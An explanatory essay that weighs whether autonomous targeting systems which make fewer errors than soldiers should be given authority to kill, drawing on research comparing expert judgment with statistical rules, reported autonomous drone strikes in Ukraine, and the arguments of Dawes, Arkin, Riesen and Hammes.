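# When statistically better automated judgment should be given authority over life and death

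## The question and the argument behind it

Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical prediction since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl found that simple rules usually match or beat trained experts. Armies began making this comparison more recently. Software can now recognize a vehicle, a weapon or a person in a camera image, and some weapons can act on the result without human supervision. If such a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, its owners have to decide whether that is a good enough reason to give it authority over whom to kill.

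A commander might face this question when her unit watches a district through drone cameras and has a system that marks the people in the video as fighters or civilians. In trials, the system misidentified fewer people than trained soldiers did with the same footage. She can have the system advise her soldiers, let it act while a soldier stands by to stop it, or let it decide on its own when to fire. The trial results are a reason to rely on the system in some way, but they don't settle which option she should choose, because a decision to fire involves more than identifying people and because trials cover only a small, orderly sample of the conditions in a war.

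Hospitals face a similar problem when a prediction determines who gets a scarce organ or bed. The problem is harder in war because a correct decision to fire kills someone, whereas a doctor's correct decision helps a patient. Even a machine that made no errors would therefore be taking lives on its own authority.

### Counting errors

*Expert judgment* is a decision a person reaches by combining information in their head. Older studies call it clinical judgment. A *statistical rule* is a fixed procedure that uses past frequencies to turn data into a prediction. Its older names are actuarial prediction and mechanical prediction. Statistical rules range from a points score a nurse adds up on paper to a trained AI model with billions of parameters. All of them use past cases, rather than the judgment of the person on duty, to set how much each piece of information counts.

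Scoring a soldier or a rule requires *ground truth*, the independently established fact that makes a decision right or wrong. The organizers of a trial have it, because they know which people in the footage were playing fighters. In war, often nobody finds out who the dead were, and the record of human mistakes is also incomplete. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A comparison that took the human error rate from such reports would make soldiers look more accurate than they are.

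In targeting, a *false positive* is a person or object wrongly marked as a lawful target, which can lead to a civilian being killed. A *false negative* is a lawful target that goes unmarked, which can leave a fighter free to kill someone else. The expected number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of the people or objects assessed that really are lawful targets.

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose the commander's district holds 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, a base rate of 5 percent. Her soldiers identify 40 of the fighters and wrongly mark 38 civilians, so they make 48 errors, counting the 10 fighters they miss. The system identifies 45 fighters and wrongly marks 19 civilians, for 24 errors. That is half as many, but about 30 percent of the 64 people it marks are civilians. If the system were used with the same accuracy in a district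 with only 10 fighters among 1,000 people, it would mark about 9 fighters and 20 civilians, so most of the people it would kill would be civilians. It would still make only half as many errors as the soldiers, about 21 against 42, but a rule that marked nobody would make 10. The number of errors is a poor guide until somebody has decided how many missed fighters are as bad as one dead civilian.

### The steps of a targeting decision

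*Warfare* divides the work of an autonomous weapon into selection and engagement. Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defense system, uses radar to find and identify an object in the sky, then calculates from its direction and speed whether to intercept it. An attack on people has to be divided into more steps, because more happens between seeing a target and shooting at it.

Targeting begins with detection, as when a camera picks up a warm shape on a roof. The next step is identification, which establishes whether the shape is a person, whether he has a rifle, and whether he belongs to the enemy's forces. Both steps are classification tasks with factual answers, and better sensors or a better model can make them more accurate.

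Then somebody has to judge whether an attack would be lawful and how much it would harm civilians. Part of this judgment is still prediction, and a statistical rule may estimate well how many people are in the building and how far the fragments will fly. The rest requires weighing the expected harm against the reason for the attack. If the shot will probably also kill two neighbors, the commander must decide whether killing the man on the roof justifies their deaths. No later discovery could settle that question the way finding a rifle would settle whether he had one.

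The strike itself is mostly aiming and timing, but if a child walks into view, the earlier judgments must be made again. The last step is assessment, which means finding out whom the strike hit. This is classification again, and it supplies the ground truth for the next comparison. Assessment can fail completely. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones flying without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor video.

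A weapon can identify its target very well without weighing whether to attack it. The Harpy, an Israeli cruise missile, circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it. The political scientist Horowitz (2016) observes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. Any judgment about the school has to come from the people who choose where and when to launch.

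Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

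Distinction, unlike proportionality, is largely a matter of classification, and it is the duty that a trial of the commander's system would measure. But the trial could miss part of even this duty. Horowitz gives the example of a soldier who spares a lawful combatant because the man looks about to surrender, where a robot would follow its orders and shoot. Unless the trial's designers thought of such cases, the robot's shot would count as a correct hit.

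Writers also disagree about whether the law requires a human to make these judgments. Small Wars Journal interprets it as requiring human judgment for all three duties, which would rule out any machine, however accurate. *Warfare* says a weapon is unlawful unless it can tell proper targets from improper ones and understand the context in which force is appropriate. A sufficiently good machine could meet that requirement.

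### Degrees of delegation

The commander's options differ in what happens if no person acts. With *advice*, the machine supplies a label, a probability or a ranked list, and nobody fires until a person orders it. With a *human veto*, the machine proposes or begins an attack, which goes ahead unless a person stops it. With *final authority*, the machine makes the final decision without a person's approval.

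Military writers use a similar scale, with a human "in," "on" or "out of" the loop. In definitions from 2012 that Horowitz quotes, the US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon has an override switch. A semiautonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

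Real weapons can fall between these categories. The United States and more than two dozen other militaries have close-in weapon systems, guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and aircraft. An operator normally picks the targets, but when too many arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode in which the computer picks them. The operator can formally still veto the computer's choices with an override switch, but *Warfare* notes that a person monitors and reacts far less well than the machine in such systems. If nobody can use the switch in time, the computer has close to final authority.

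The scale also has a problem at its other end. Horowitz writes that if a homing missile "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. These weapons differ in what is still undecided at launch. A homing missile only has to reach a target that a pilot has already chosen, while the Harpy's launch crew leaves open which radar it will hit, and the launch of a drone hunting for soldiers leaves open who will die. Horowitz expects the risk of failure to grow as the machine does more to distinguish between targets, and he worries less about single munitions than about aircraft that patrol for insurgents or software that plans whole operations.

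### The first reported killings

The earliest recorded case of machines being given final authority to kill is a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. According to Small Wars Journal, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and attacked without human input. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that at least two soldiers died. The account comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, people distinguished soldiers from civilians beforehand, by choosing an area they believed held only enemy soldiers.

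More evidence supports the second case. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others of its type. They found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The group of about six drones that attacked that day sent no radio signals. The minicomputer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, and the experts who examined its code said it showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. They believe that an operator programs a drone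 to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the drone picks the final target itself. These findings come from one side in the war, though Times reporters saw the minicomputers in two similar drones.

*Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a drone heading for propane tanks hit a wall and exploded before reaching them, killing three people. The software had not mistaken the people for targets, and it may have recognized the tanks correctly. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes. A trial that scored only how well the software recognized propane tanks would have missed these deaths.

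Both armies are going further. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, but its former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said its forces are testing AI of that kind in Crimea. No treaty prevents this, and a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to more talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

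### The fewer-errors argument

The hope that machines would do better predates these weapons. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, said that robot soldiers do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders, and added, "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes." Horowitz makes the same case more carefully, arguing that human soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge and fatigue, and that a machine free of these might kill fewer civilians. A defender needs six premises to get from this argument to the conclusion that the commander should let the machine decide when to fire.

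1. In tests, the machine errs less than people do.
2. The tests count the errors that matter, and count them correctly.
3. The conditions of use resemble the tests.
4. The machine's errors are not so much larger, or so much more correlated, that they outweigh their lower frequency.
5. No arrangement that leaves a person the last word does better.
6. Letting the machine decide sacrifices nothing of comparable moral weight.

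The argument is comparative, and premise 1 already grants that machines make mistakes, so the fact that they do is no objection. But a good trial result supports only premise 1. The argument also needs premise 2 because a weapon can kill the wrong people without misidentifying anything, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show. It needs premise 3 because software that is reliable in the conditions its makers planned for can be unreliable outside them. In 2016, Horowitz took some comfort in the thought that militaries were very unlikely to use autonomous munitions unless these were demonstrably better than the weapons they already had. Ten years later Russia used an experimental system against a city, so an army's use of a weapon is weak evidence that the weapon has passed a good test.

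Premise 4 is the step from the number of errors to the amount of harm. A hundred soldiers will mostly make different mistakes at different times, but a hundred drones running one model can all make the same mistake at the same time. Errors are correlated when they occur together because many decisions depend on the same model, data or fault.

Showing that the machine outperforms unaided soldiers is not enough to establish premise 5. The machine must also be compared with soldiers who have its advice and soldiers who can stop it, because either combination might outperform both the machine alone and soldiers alone.

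Premise 6 is a moral claim, so no trial could establish it. The main losses its critics allege are the dignity of the person killed and the presence of somebody who can answer for the death. Earlier premises also rest on value judgments, since premise 2 depends on which errors matter and premise 4 on how much worse one error is than another.

The practical consequences depend on which premise fails. If premise 3 fails, the commander could still use the system in places that resemble the trials. If premise 5 fails, she should keep a soldier on the switch. If premise 6 fails, the result would be most serious for the machine's defenders, because greater accuracy might not fix the problem. Each premise is therefore examined separately below, starting with the claim that machines make fewer errors in tests, which is supported by some seventy years of evidence.

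## What studies of experts and statistical rules found

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from prisons, hospitals and universities, where researchers could wait and see whose predictions came true. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as age, offense and work history, giving one point for each fact in the man's favor. The computer scientist Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points failed on parole, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

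Prison psychiatrists had also given opinions on the men. One psychiatrist's predictions of success were right 85 percent of the time, a second's 80 percent, and those from Burgess's score, with a cutoff of ten points, 86 percent. For predictions of failure, the figures were 30, 51 and 51 percent. The psychiatrists were undecided about many men, whereas the score covered everyone. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts three psychiatrists instead of two, and puts them slightly ahead of the score at predicting success but far behind it at predicting failure.

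Burgess gave points for characteristics that went with a below-average failure rate in these same records, so he was partly testing the score on the cases that had shaped it, which favored the score. Grove and Meehl think this made little difference, because he had thousands of cases and did not tune any weights. A bigger problem with acting on such a score is that 49 percent of the men it marked as likely failures succeeded, and a parole board that followed it would have kept those men in prison.

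Illinois used the method only as advice. From 1933, a sociologist sent the parole board a statement of the statistical odds in each case, and the board made the decision (Burgess, 1936, *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*).

### Meehl's review and the studies that followed

Other researchers gave the experts a larger advantage. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshmen's grades from an aptitude test and a high school record. The counselors also had further test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

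Wittman (1941) tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale's predictions were correct for about 81 percent of patients, compared with about 45 percent for the hospital's psychiatrists. These percentages are averages of the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, weighted by the number of patients in each group. The scale did better even though many of its 30 items were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work.

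In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He thought a fair comparison required giving the expert at least the information used in the rule, since otherwise the test would measure the difference in information. The rule also had to be tested on new cases, because a formula fitted to old cases partly fits chance patterns in them and so looks more accurate than it will be on new ones. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study but one, and a later correction of that study's statistics changed its result to a tie.

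The best-known test after Meehl's book used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked 29 judges to decide from the profiles whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. His own rule added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a fixed cutoff. The rule classified 70 percent of the patients correctly. The judges averaged 62 percent, and the best judge reached 67 percent.

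Leli and Filskov (1984) found a larger gap in the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. They derived a rule from one set of patients and tested it on another, where it was right 83 percent of the time. Inexperienced clinicians with the same test results were right 63 percent of the time and experienced ones 58 percent.

### How often the experts won

Single studies can mislead because researchers may publish the striking ones, so Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and human behavior in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They counted a clear win only when one method was more accurate by a margin about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The rule won in 46 percent of the studies, the experts won in 6 percent, and 48 percent were ties. Other ways of analyzing the data raised the experts'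 share to as much as 16 percent.

The experts in most of these studies had more information than the rule, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight studies where experts did better, hoping to find a field in which people should be left to decide. They found none, and they attribute the eight results to chance and the experts' extra information. Experience and training made little difference to how experts compared with the rules. Clinicians did worse relative to the rules in studies that included interviews, which many clinicians regard as their best source.

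Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate on average. According to Recht, the statistical methods did better in 52 percent of these comparisons, the practitioners did better in 10 percent, and the two tied in 38 percent.

Both reviews therefore support a more modest claim than the famous cases suggest, which is that rules are rarely less accurate than experts but often only match them. Grove and Meehl argue that when the two are equally accurate, the rule should be preferred because it is usually cheaper. That is reasonable for sorting college applicants, but saving a little staff time is a poor reason to let a machine kill people if it is no more accurate than the soldiers it replaces.

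The reviewers also left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the rule had to cover every case. This was sensible, because clinicians who skip the hard cases look better than they are. But a soldier who is unsure can often hold fire and keep watching, and knowing when to do this is part of his skill. A weapon's makers could program it to hold fire below a certain level of confidence. A trial that forced both to answer every time would not measure how well either one judges when to wait.

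Medicine provides the most important counterevidence. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of the people who were ill. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in only two, and in both of those two it also wrongly marked more healthy people as ill. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences came from where each side set its threshold for calling somebody ill. If so, a rule may seem more accurate than doctors when it only has a different threshold. The same could happen in a trial of a targeting system, so its organizers would need to report false positives and false negatives separately.

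### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts usually know which facts matter but are much worse at combining them. His clearest example is a study by Einhorn (1972), in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had lived. The ratings had almost no relation to survival time, but an equation that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict it.

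Combining facts is hard partly because they come in different units. Dawes asks the reader to compare a graduate applicant who has an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Most people agree that a strength on one measure should make up for a weakness on the other, but few have a good way to decide how much, because they don't know how widely each number varies among applicants or how well it predicts success.

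Experts are also inconsistent. A tired clinician may rate a patient differently from an identical one she saw the week before, but an equation always gives the same result for the same facts. A model of an expert can therefore outperform that expert. Researchers record a judge's answers to many cases, fit an equation that predicts those answers from the facts of each case, and then use the equation in place of the judge. Although researchers fit such equations without data on what happened to the patients, the equations outperformed 26 of Goldberg's 29 judges.

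A formula known as the lens model equation explains how this can happen. Kaufmann and Wittmann use it to split a judge's accuracy, the correlation $r_a$ between the judge's answers and the outcomes, into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear equation predicts the outcome from the recorded facts. $R_s$ measures how closely a linear equation can reproduce the judge's answers, which serves as a measure of consistency. $G$ is the agreement between those two equations, and $C$ measures what the judge gets right that neither equation contains. The model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is $G R_e$.

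If $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.6 and $R_s$ is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.54 and the judge's is 0.43 plus 0.48 times $C$. The judge therefore needs a $C$ of more than about 0.23 to beat the model of herself. To reach that, her departures from the equation must reflect real insight often enough to make up for those that are noise.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, applied this analysis to 52 tasks from 35 studies. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the tasks, but the average gain in correlation was small, at 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The gain over experts was too small to distinguish from zero, but they did not find clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

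Researchers once thought that a model of a judge works because it extracts the judge's wisdom and removes the noise. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this idea by building equations with random weights. They put all the facts on a common scale and decided in advance only whether each fact should count for or against the outcome. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome for four of their tasks. The last column is for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

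| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so most of the gain must have come from adding up sensible facts consistently. The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same facts tend to produce similar rankings. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates 0.80 with one that counts the second double. However, the judges' 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from only 23 students, and even the best correlations in the table leave most of the variation in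 outcomes unexplained.

People still had to choose which facts to use and say whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes regards this as the experts' real contribution, and it is a large one, because the wrong facts would have ruined every equation in the table. Modern AI models that recognize targets learn much of this from labeled images instead, so their makers depend on the people who collected and labeled the images.

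Experts might correct their weights if they learned how their predictions turned out, but they often don't find out. A parole board never sees how the men it kept in prison would have behaved outside. Dawes adds that people sometimes make their own predictions come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service and then gets one. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and in the four temperature and rainfall tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann included, replacing the forecasters with models of themselves brought no gain. That result came from only four forecasters, but it is what one would expect if feedback helps. Soldiers who never learn whom they killed are in a position more like the parole board's. Missing feedback gives a statistical rule no advantage, because the rule also needs records of what happened.

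### Why averages favor the rule

Recht gives a different explanation, based on how researchers score predictions rather than how people think. In his argument, each case has recorded features $x$ and an outcome, written 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Somebody makes a prediction $p$ for each case and receives a penalty $S$ that depends on the prediction and the outcome. The best predictor is the one with the lowest average penalty.

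The next step is to require that cases with the same recorded features receive the same prediction. Recht can then sort the cases into groups with identical features. Let $w_x$ be the fraction of all cases that fall into a group, $p_x$ the prediction that the whole group receives, and $q_x$ the share of the group in which the outcome happened. The average penalty becomes

$$\bar{S} = \sum_x w_x \left[(1-q_x)\,S(p_x, 0) + q_x\,S(p_x, 1)\right]$$

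Each group has its own term in this sum, so the sum is smallest when each group's prediction minimizes its bracket. That prediction depends only on the penalty and $q_x$, the frequency of the outcome in cases that look the same on paper. The best possible prediction for any case therefore comes from a statistical rule.

Suppose a targeting trial includes 100 people with identical recorded features, of whom 20 are fighters, and every error counts equally. The best rule based on those features marks no one and makes 20 errors. If a soldier instead marks 20 people on hunches no better than chance, he will find about four fighters, miss 16 and wrongly mark 16 civilians, for about 32 errors. He would make fewer errors than the rule only if more than half of the people he marked were fighters.

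Meehl had made the same point without algebra. He concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word," because when a clinician insists that a case is different, researchers can count how often such claims are right.

The best rule depends on the penalties for errors as much as on the frequencies. If the trial's organizers decided that wrongly marking one civilian was as bad as missing nine fighters, the best rule would mark a group only if more than 90 percent of its members were fighters. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that once people have chosen the measure of success, the best decision follows mechanically. The figure of nine is the organizers' choice and does not come from the data. A general who chose two instead would get a different "best" rule from the same trial, and following it would kill more civilians.

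The argument explains why studies in such different fields have reached similar results. But it identifies the best rule in hindsight, when all the frequencies are known, whereas a real rule has to estimate them from past cases. An expert could beat a rule built on too few cases or on out-of-date ones. Dawes notes that an equation may need 15 or 20 cases for each fact it uses before its fitted weights do better than equal weights.

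The argument also assumes that the expert knows only the recorded features. An expert who notices something decisive that the rule leaves out, which Meehl called a broken-leg case, can in principle do better than the best rule. Sarbin's counselors had extra information of this kind and still did not beat the equation. Recht's algebra cannot explain their result, because it covers only experts and rules with the same information. Dawes's explanation can, since extra facts are of little use to someone who combines them badly. That would explain why people usually fail to beat a good rule even when they know more than the recorded facts, on which Recht shows it is already very hard to beat.

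### Doctors and current AI

The rules in the older studies were mostly points scores and short equations, which could use only information that somebody had turned into numbers. Language models can work from a doctor's written notes and answer in words. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians, using the records of just under 80 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. Other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing which were the model's. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of the patients, and each physician did so for about half. The gap narrowed as more information arrived.

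In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani, Kelly and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the AI starts with a short description and has to ask questions and order tests. An AI system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly, while experienced physicians averaged 20 percent. The size of this gap is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the journal publishes such cases for being unusual, the physicians were generalists, and they could not look anything up or consult a specialist.

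The emergency department study is the better guide, because its patients were not chosen for their difficulty and the doctors saw the same records as the model. Its main limitation is that it tested second opinions based on text. The model did not examine anyone and relied on nurses and doctors to notice and record symptoms, much as Einhorn's equation relied on the pathologists. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. The results also differ sharply from the near ties that Sanders and colleagues found with the simpler rules of ten years earlier.

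### Which parts of a targeting decision qualify

Meehl limited his case for replacing experts with rules to questions with a small number of possible answers, information that a machine can read, and predictions that somebody can later check. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Language models have loosened the first two limits, since they can propose almost any diagnosis and read the ordinary prose of emergency department notes. The third limit remains. Brodeur and colleagues could score the model only because they had the patients' later diagnoses.

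The steps of a targeting decision meet these limits to different degrees.

| Step | Few possible answers | Recorded information | Checkable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person or object | Yes | Yes | Yes in a trial, often in war |
| Identifying a lawful target | Yes | Partly: a rifle may be visible, an intention to surrender may not | Yes in a trial, often not in war |
| Predicting civilian harm | No, but a range of estimates will do | Partly | Sometimes, if someone can reach the site |
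| Weighing that harm against the military advantage | Yes: attack or hold fire | Partly | No |
| Aiming and timing the strike | No, but the error is measurable | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing whom the strike hit | Yes | Often not | Only with independent evidence from the site |

The research therefore makes premise 1 plausible for detection and identification, the steps the commander's trial tested. But a rule can be badly built, and nearly half of the pooled studies ended in ties, so she would still need the results for her own system to establish the premise for that weapon.

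The research gives much less support to letting a machine weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. No later discovery can settle whether that judgment was right, so nobody can calculate an error rate for either the machine or the commander. A model could learn to predict what experienced commanders would decide, and it might apply their standards more consistently than they do. But predicting their decisions accurately would not show that the deaths were justified.

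A formula can still help with such a decision if people supply the values. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. While the two sides argued about particular bullets, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each of these should count, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. The formula's top-rated bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The experts could test their ratings by firing the bullets, but no test could show that equal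 weights were correct, so the council had to take responsibility for them.

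## The moral case for deferring, and why people resist

When a professional ignores a rule that is more accurate than she is, the extra errors harm other people. For this reason, Dawes drew an ethical conclusion from the research on prediction. In a 2002 article, *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, he discussed professionals who believe they must exercise judgment when a decision is critical to somebody's life. He argued that they should use a well-tested rule if it predicts better than they do in the relevant setting, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction."

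Some professionals prefer a compromise in which they use the rule to inform their own judgment. Dawes also rejected this, and thought psychologists had no justification for it. He argued that psychologists have a duty to use the better rule, because clients should get the best prediction available and because clinicians should not attempt what they cannot do.

The civilians in the footage have the most at stake in the commander's case. If her unit fired at everyone marked in the invented district, relying on the soldiers instead of the system would kill 19 more civilians and leave five more fighters alive. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families by saying that a person had made the decision. The legal duty of precaution also favors relying on the system.

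But Dawes told professionals to withdraw from the prediction, and only part of the commander's decision is a prediction. The more accurate judge should decide whether the man on the roof is a fighter. The commander's decision also depends on whether killing him would justify the deaths of two neighbors, and more accurate predictions don't settle that. The argument therefore supports letting the system identify targets, but not yet giving it final authority to fire.

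### Machines without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the argument in his 2009 book relied mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. Given this record, Arkin argued that a robot needs only to behave better than the average soldier.

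Besides being free of anger and fatigue, a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may have to shoot before he knows what the man is reaching for, whereas a robot can wait, because its loss costs only money. Arkin's design takes advantage of this by making "no fire" the default. The software checks each attack against the law, the rules for that operation and a list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and it blocks the shot unless the attack meets every condition. A human operator can override the block, but gets a warning that the attack may be a war crime.

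According to Dakota Digital Academy, a drone built this way would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US forces attacked in October 2015. That is plausible if somebody had loaded the hospital's coordinates, or if the drone could recognize a medical emblem on the roof. But the same software could warn the crew of an ordinary aircraft, so the example is a better reason to install the check than to remove the crew.

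The argument also depends on who builds the machine. No robot feels fear, but a robot is cautious only if its designers make it so, and another army could make "fire" the default. Critics add that nobody can write a rule for every battlefield situation. Some researchers would therefore train machines on moral examples as well as giving them rules. Arkin objected that such a machine could not justify its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict them. His objection now applies to his own design too, because its checks depend on recognizing people and emblems, and modern recognition software also learns from examples.

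### Sparing one's own soldiers

Dawes's and Arkin's arguments both depend on the machine being better than people. But nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled ended in ties, and a tie in accuracy gives the commander no reason to prefer the machine. The philosopher Erich Riesen offers a different reason to prefer it in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA.

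Riesen starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. A state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it should replace crewed aircraft with drones if the drones do the job as well. Riesen extends this principle to autonomous weapons, although Strawser thought the objections to them outweighed it. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is physically safe, but Riesen argues that she still risks trauma and guilt, and that the state should spare her these as well. He concludes that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled one, the state has strong moral reasons to use it.

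The unusual part of his argument is that he treats blame as a harm to the person who bears it. He imagines a possible strike on a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander or a panel of 11 people could decide, and both are equally likely to be right. Riesen prefers the panel, because he thinks that carrying twice as much blame is more than twice as bad. Suppose the harm grows with the square of a person's share. If $n$ people divide an amount of blame $c$ equally, the total harm is

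$$n\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{c^2}{n}$$

The panel would then suffer one-eleventh as much as the lone commander. The square is only an illustration, but the larger group would suffer less with any power greater than one. Riesen thinks autonomous weapons would have a similar effect, since designers, testers and regulators would share the blame for many of the weapons' mistakes.

This calculation treats blame as a fixed amount that people can divide, but each member who votes for a wrongful killing may be fully to blame for it. It also leaves out the victims' families, who may want one person to answer for the death and would gain nothing from blame spread across a company.

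Riesen's second argument is that an expendable machine could use nonlethal weapons where soldiers would have to shoot, or destroy a man's gun instead of killing him. He accepts that a remotely controlled machine could do the same. He concludes only that states should keep developing autonomous weapons and should not ban them now, and he leaves open whether the objections to using them are stronger.

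The military analyst T. X. Hammes goes further in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. He argues that people cannot direct each drone when thousands are in the air and jamming cuts their radio links, and that a country that insists on doing so may lose the war and see many of its citizens killed. Hammes accepts that it was right to refuse autonomy in the American drone campaigns, where analysts had days or weeks to study a target. Because his argument rests on military need, it could apply even to a machine that made somewhat more errors than people.

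| Argument | Empirical premises | Moral premises |
|---|---|---|
| Dawes | A tested rule predicts better than professionals in this setting, and better than professionals who use it to inform their judgment | The people affected should get the best available prediction |
| Arkin | Fear, anger and fatigue lead soldiers to break the law; designers can build a machine that obeys it better | Doing better than the average soldier is good enough |
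| Riesen | The weapon obeys the law as well as human-controlled ones; it reduces deaths, trauma and blame among soldiers, and nothing else feasible would do so | A state in a just war should spare its soldiers all three |
| Hammes | People cannot direct the number of drones that a major war requires; refusing autonomy would cost more lives | A state should not send citizens to war without the weapons to win |

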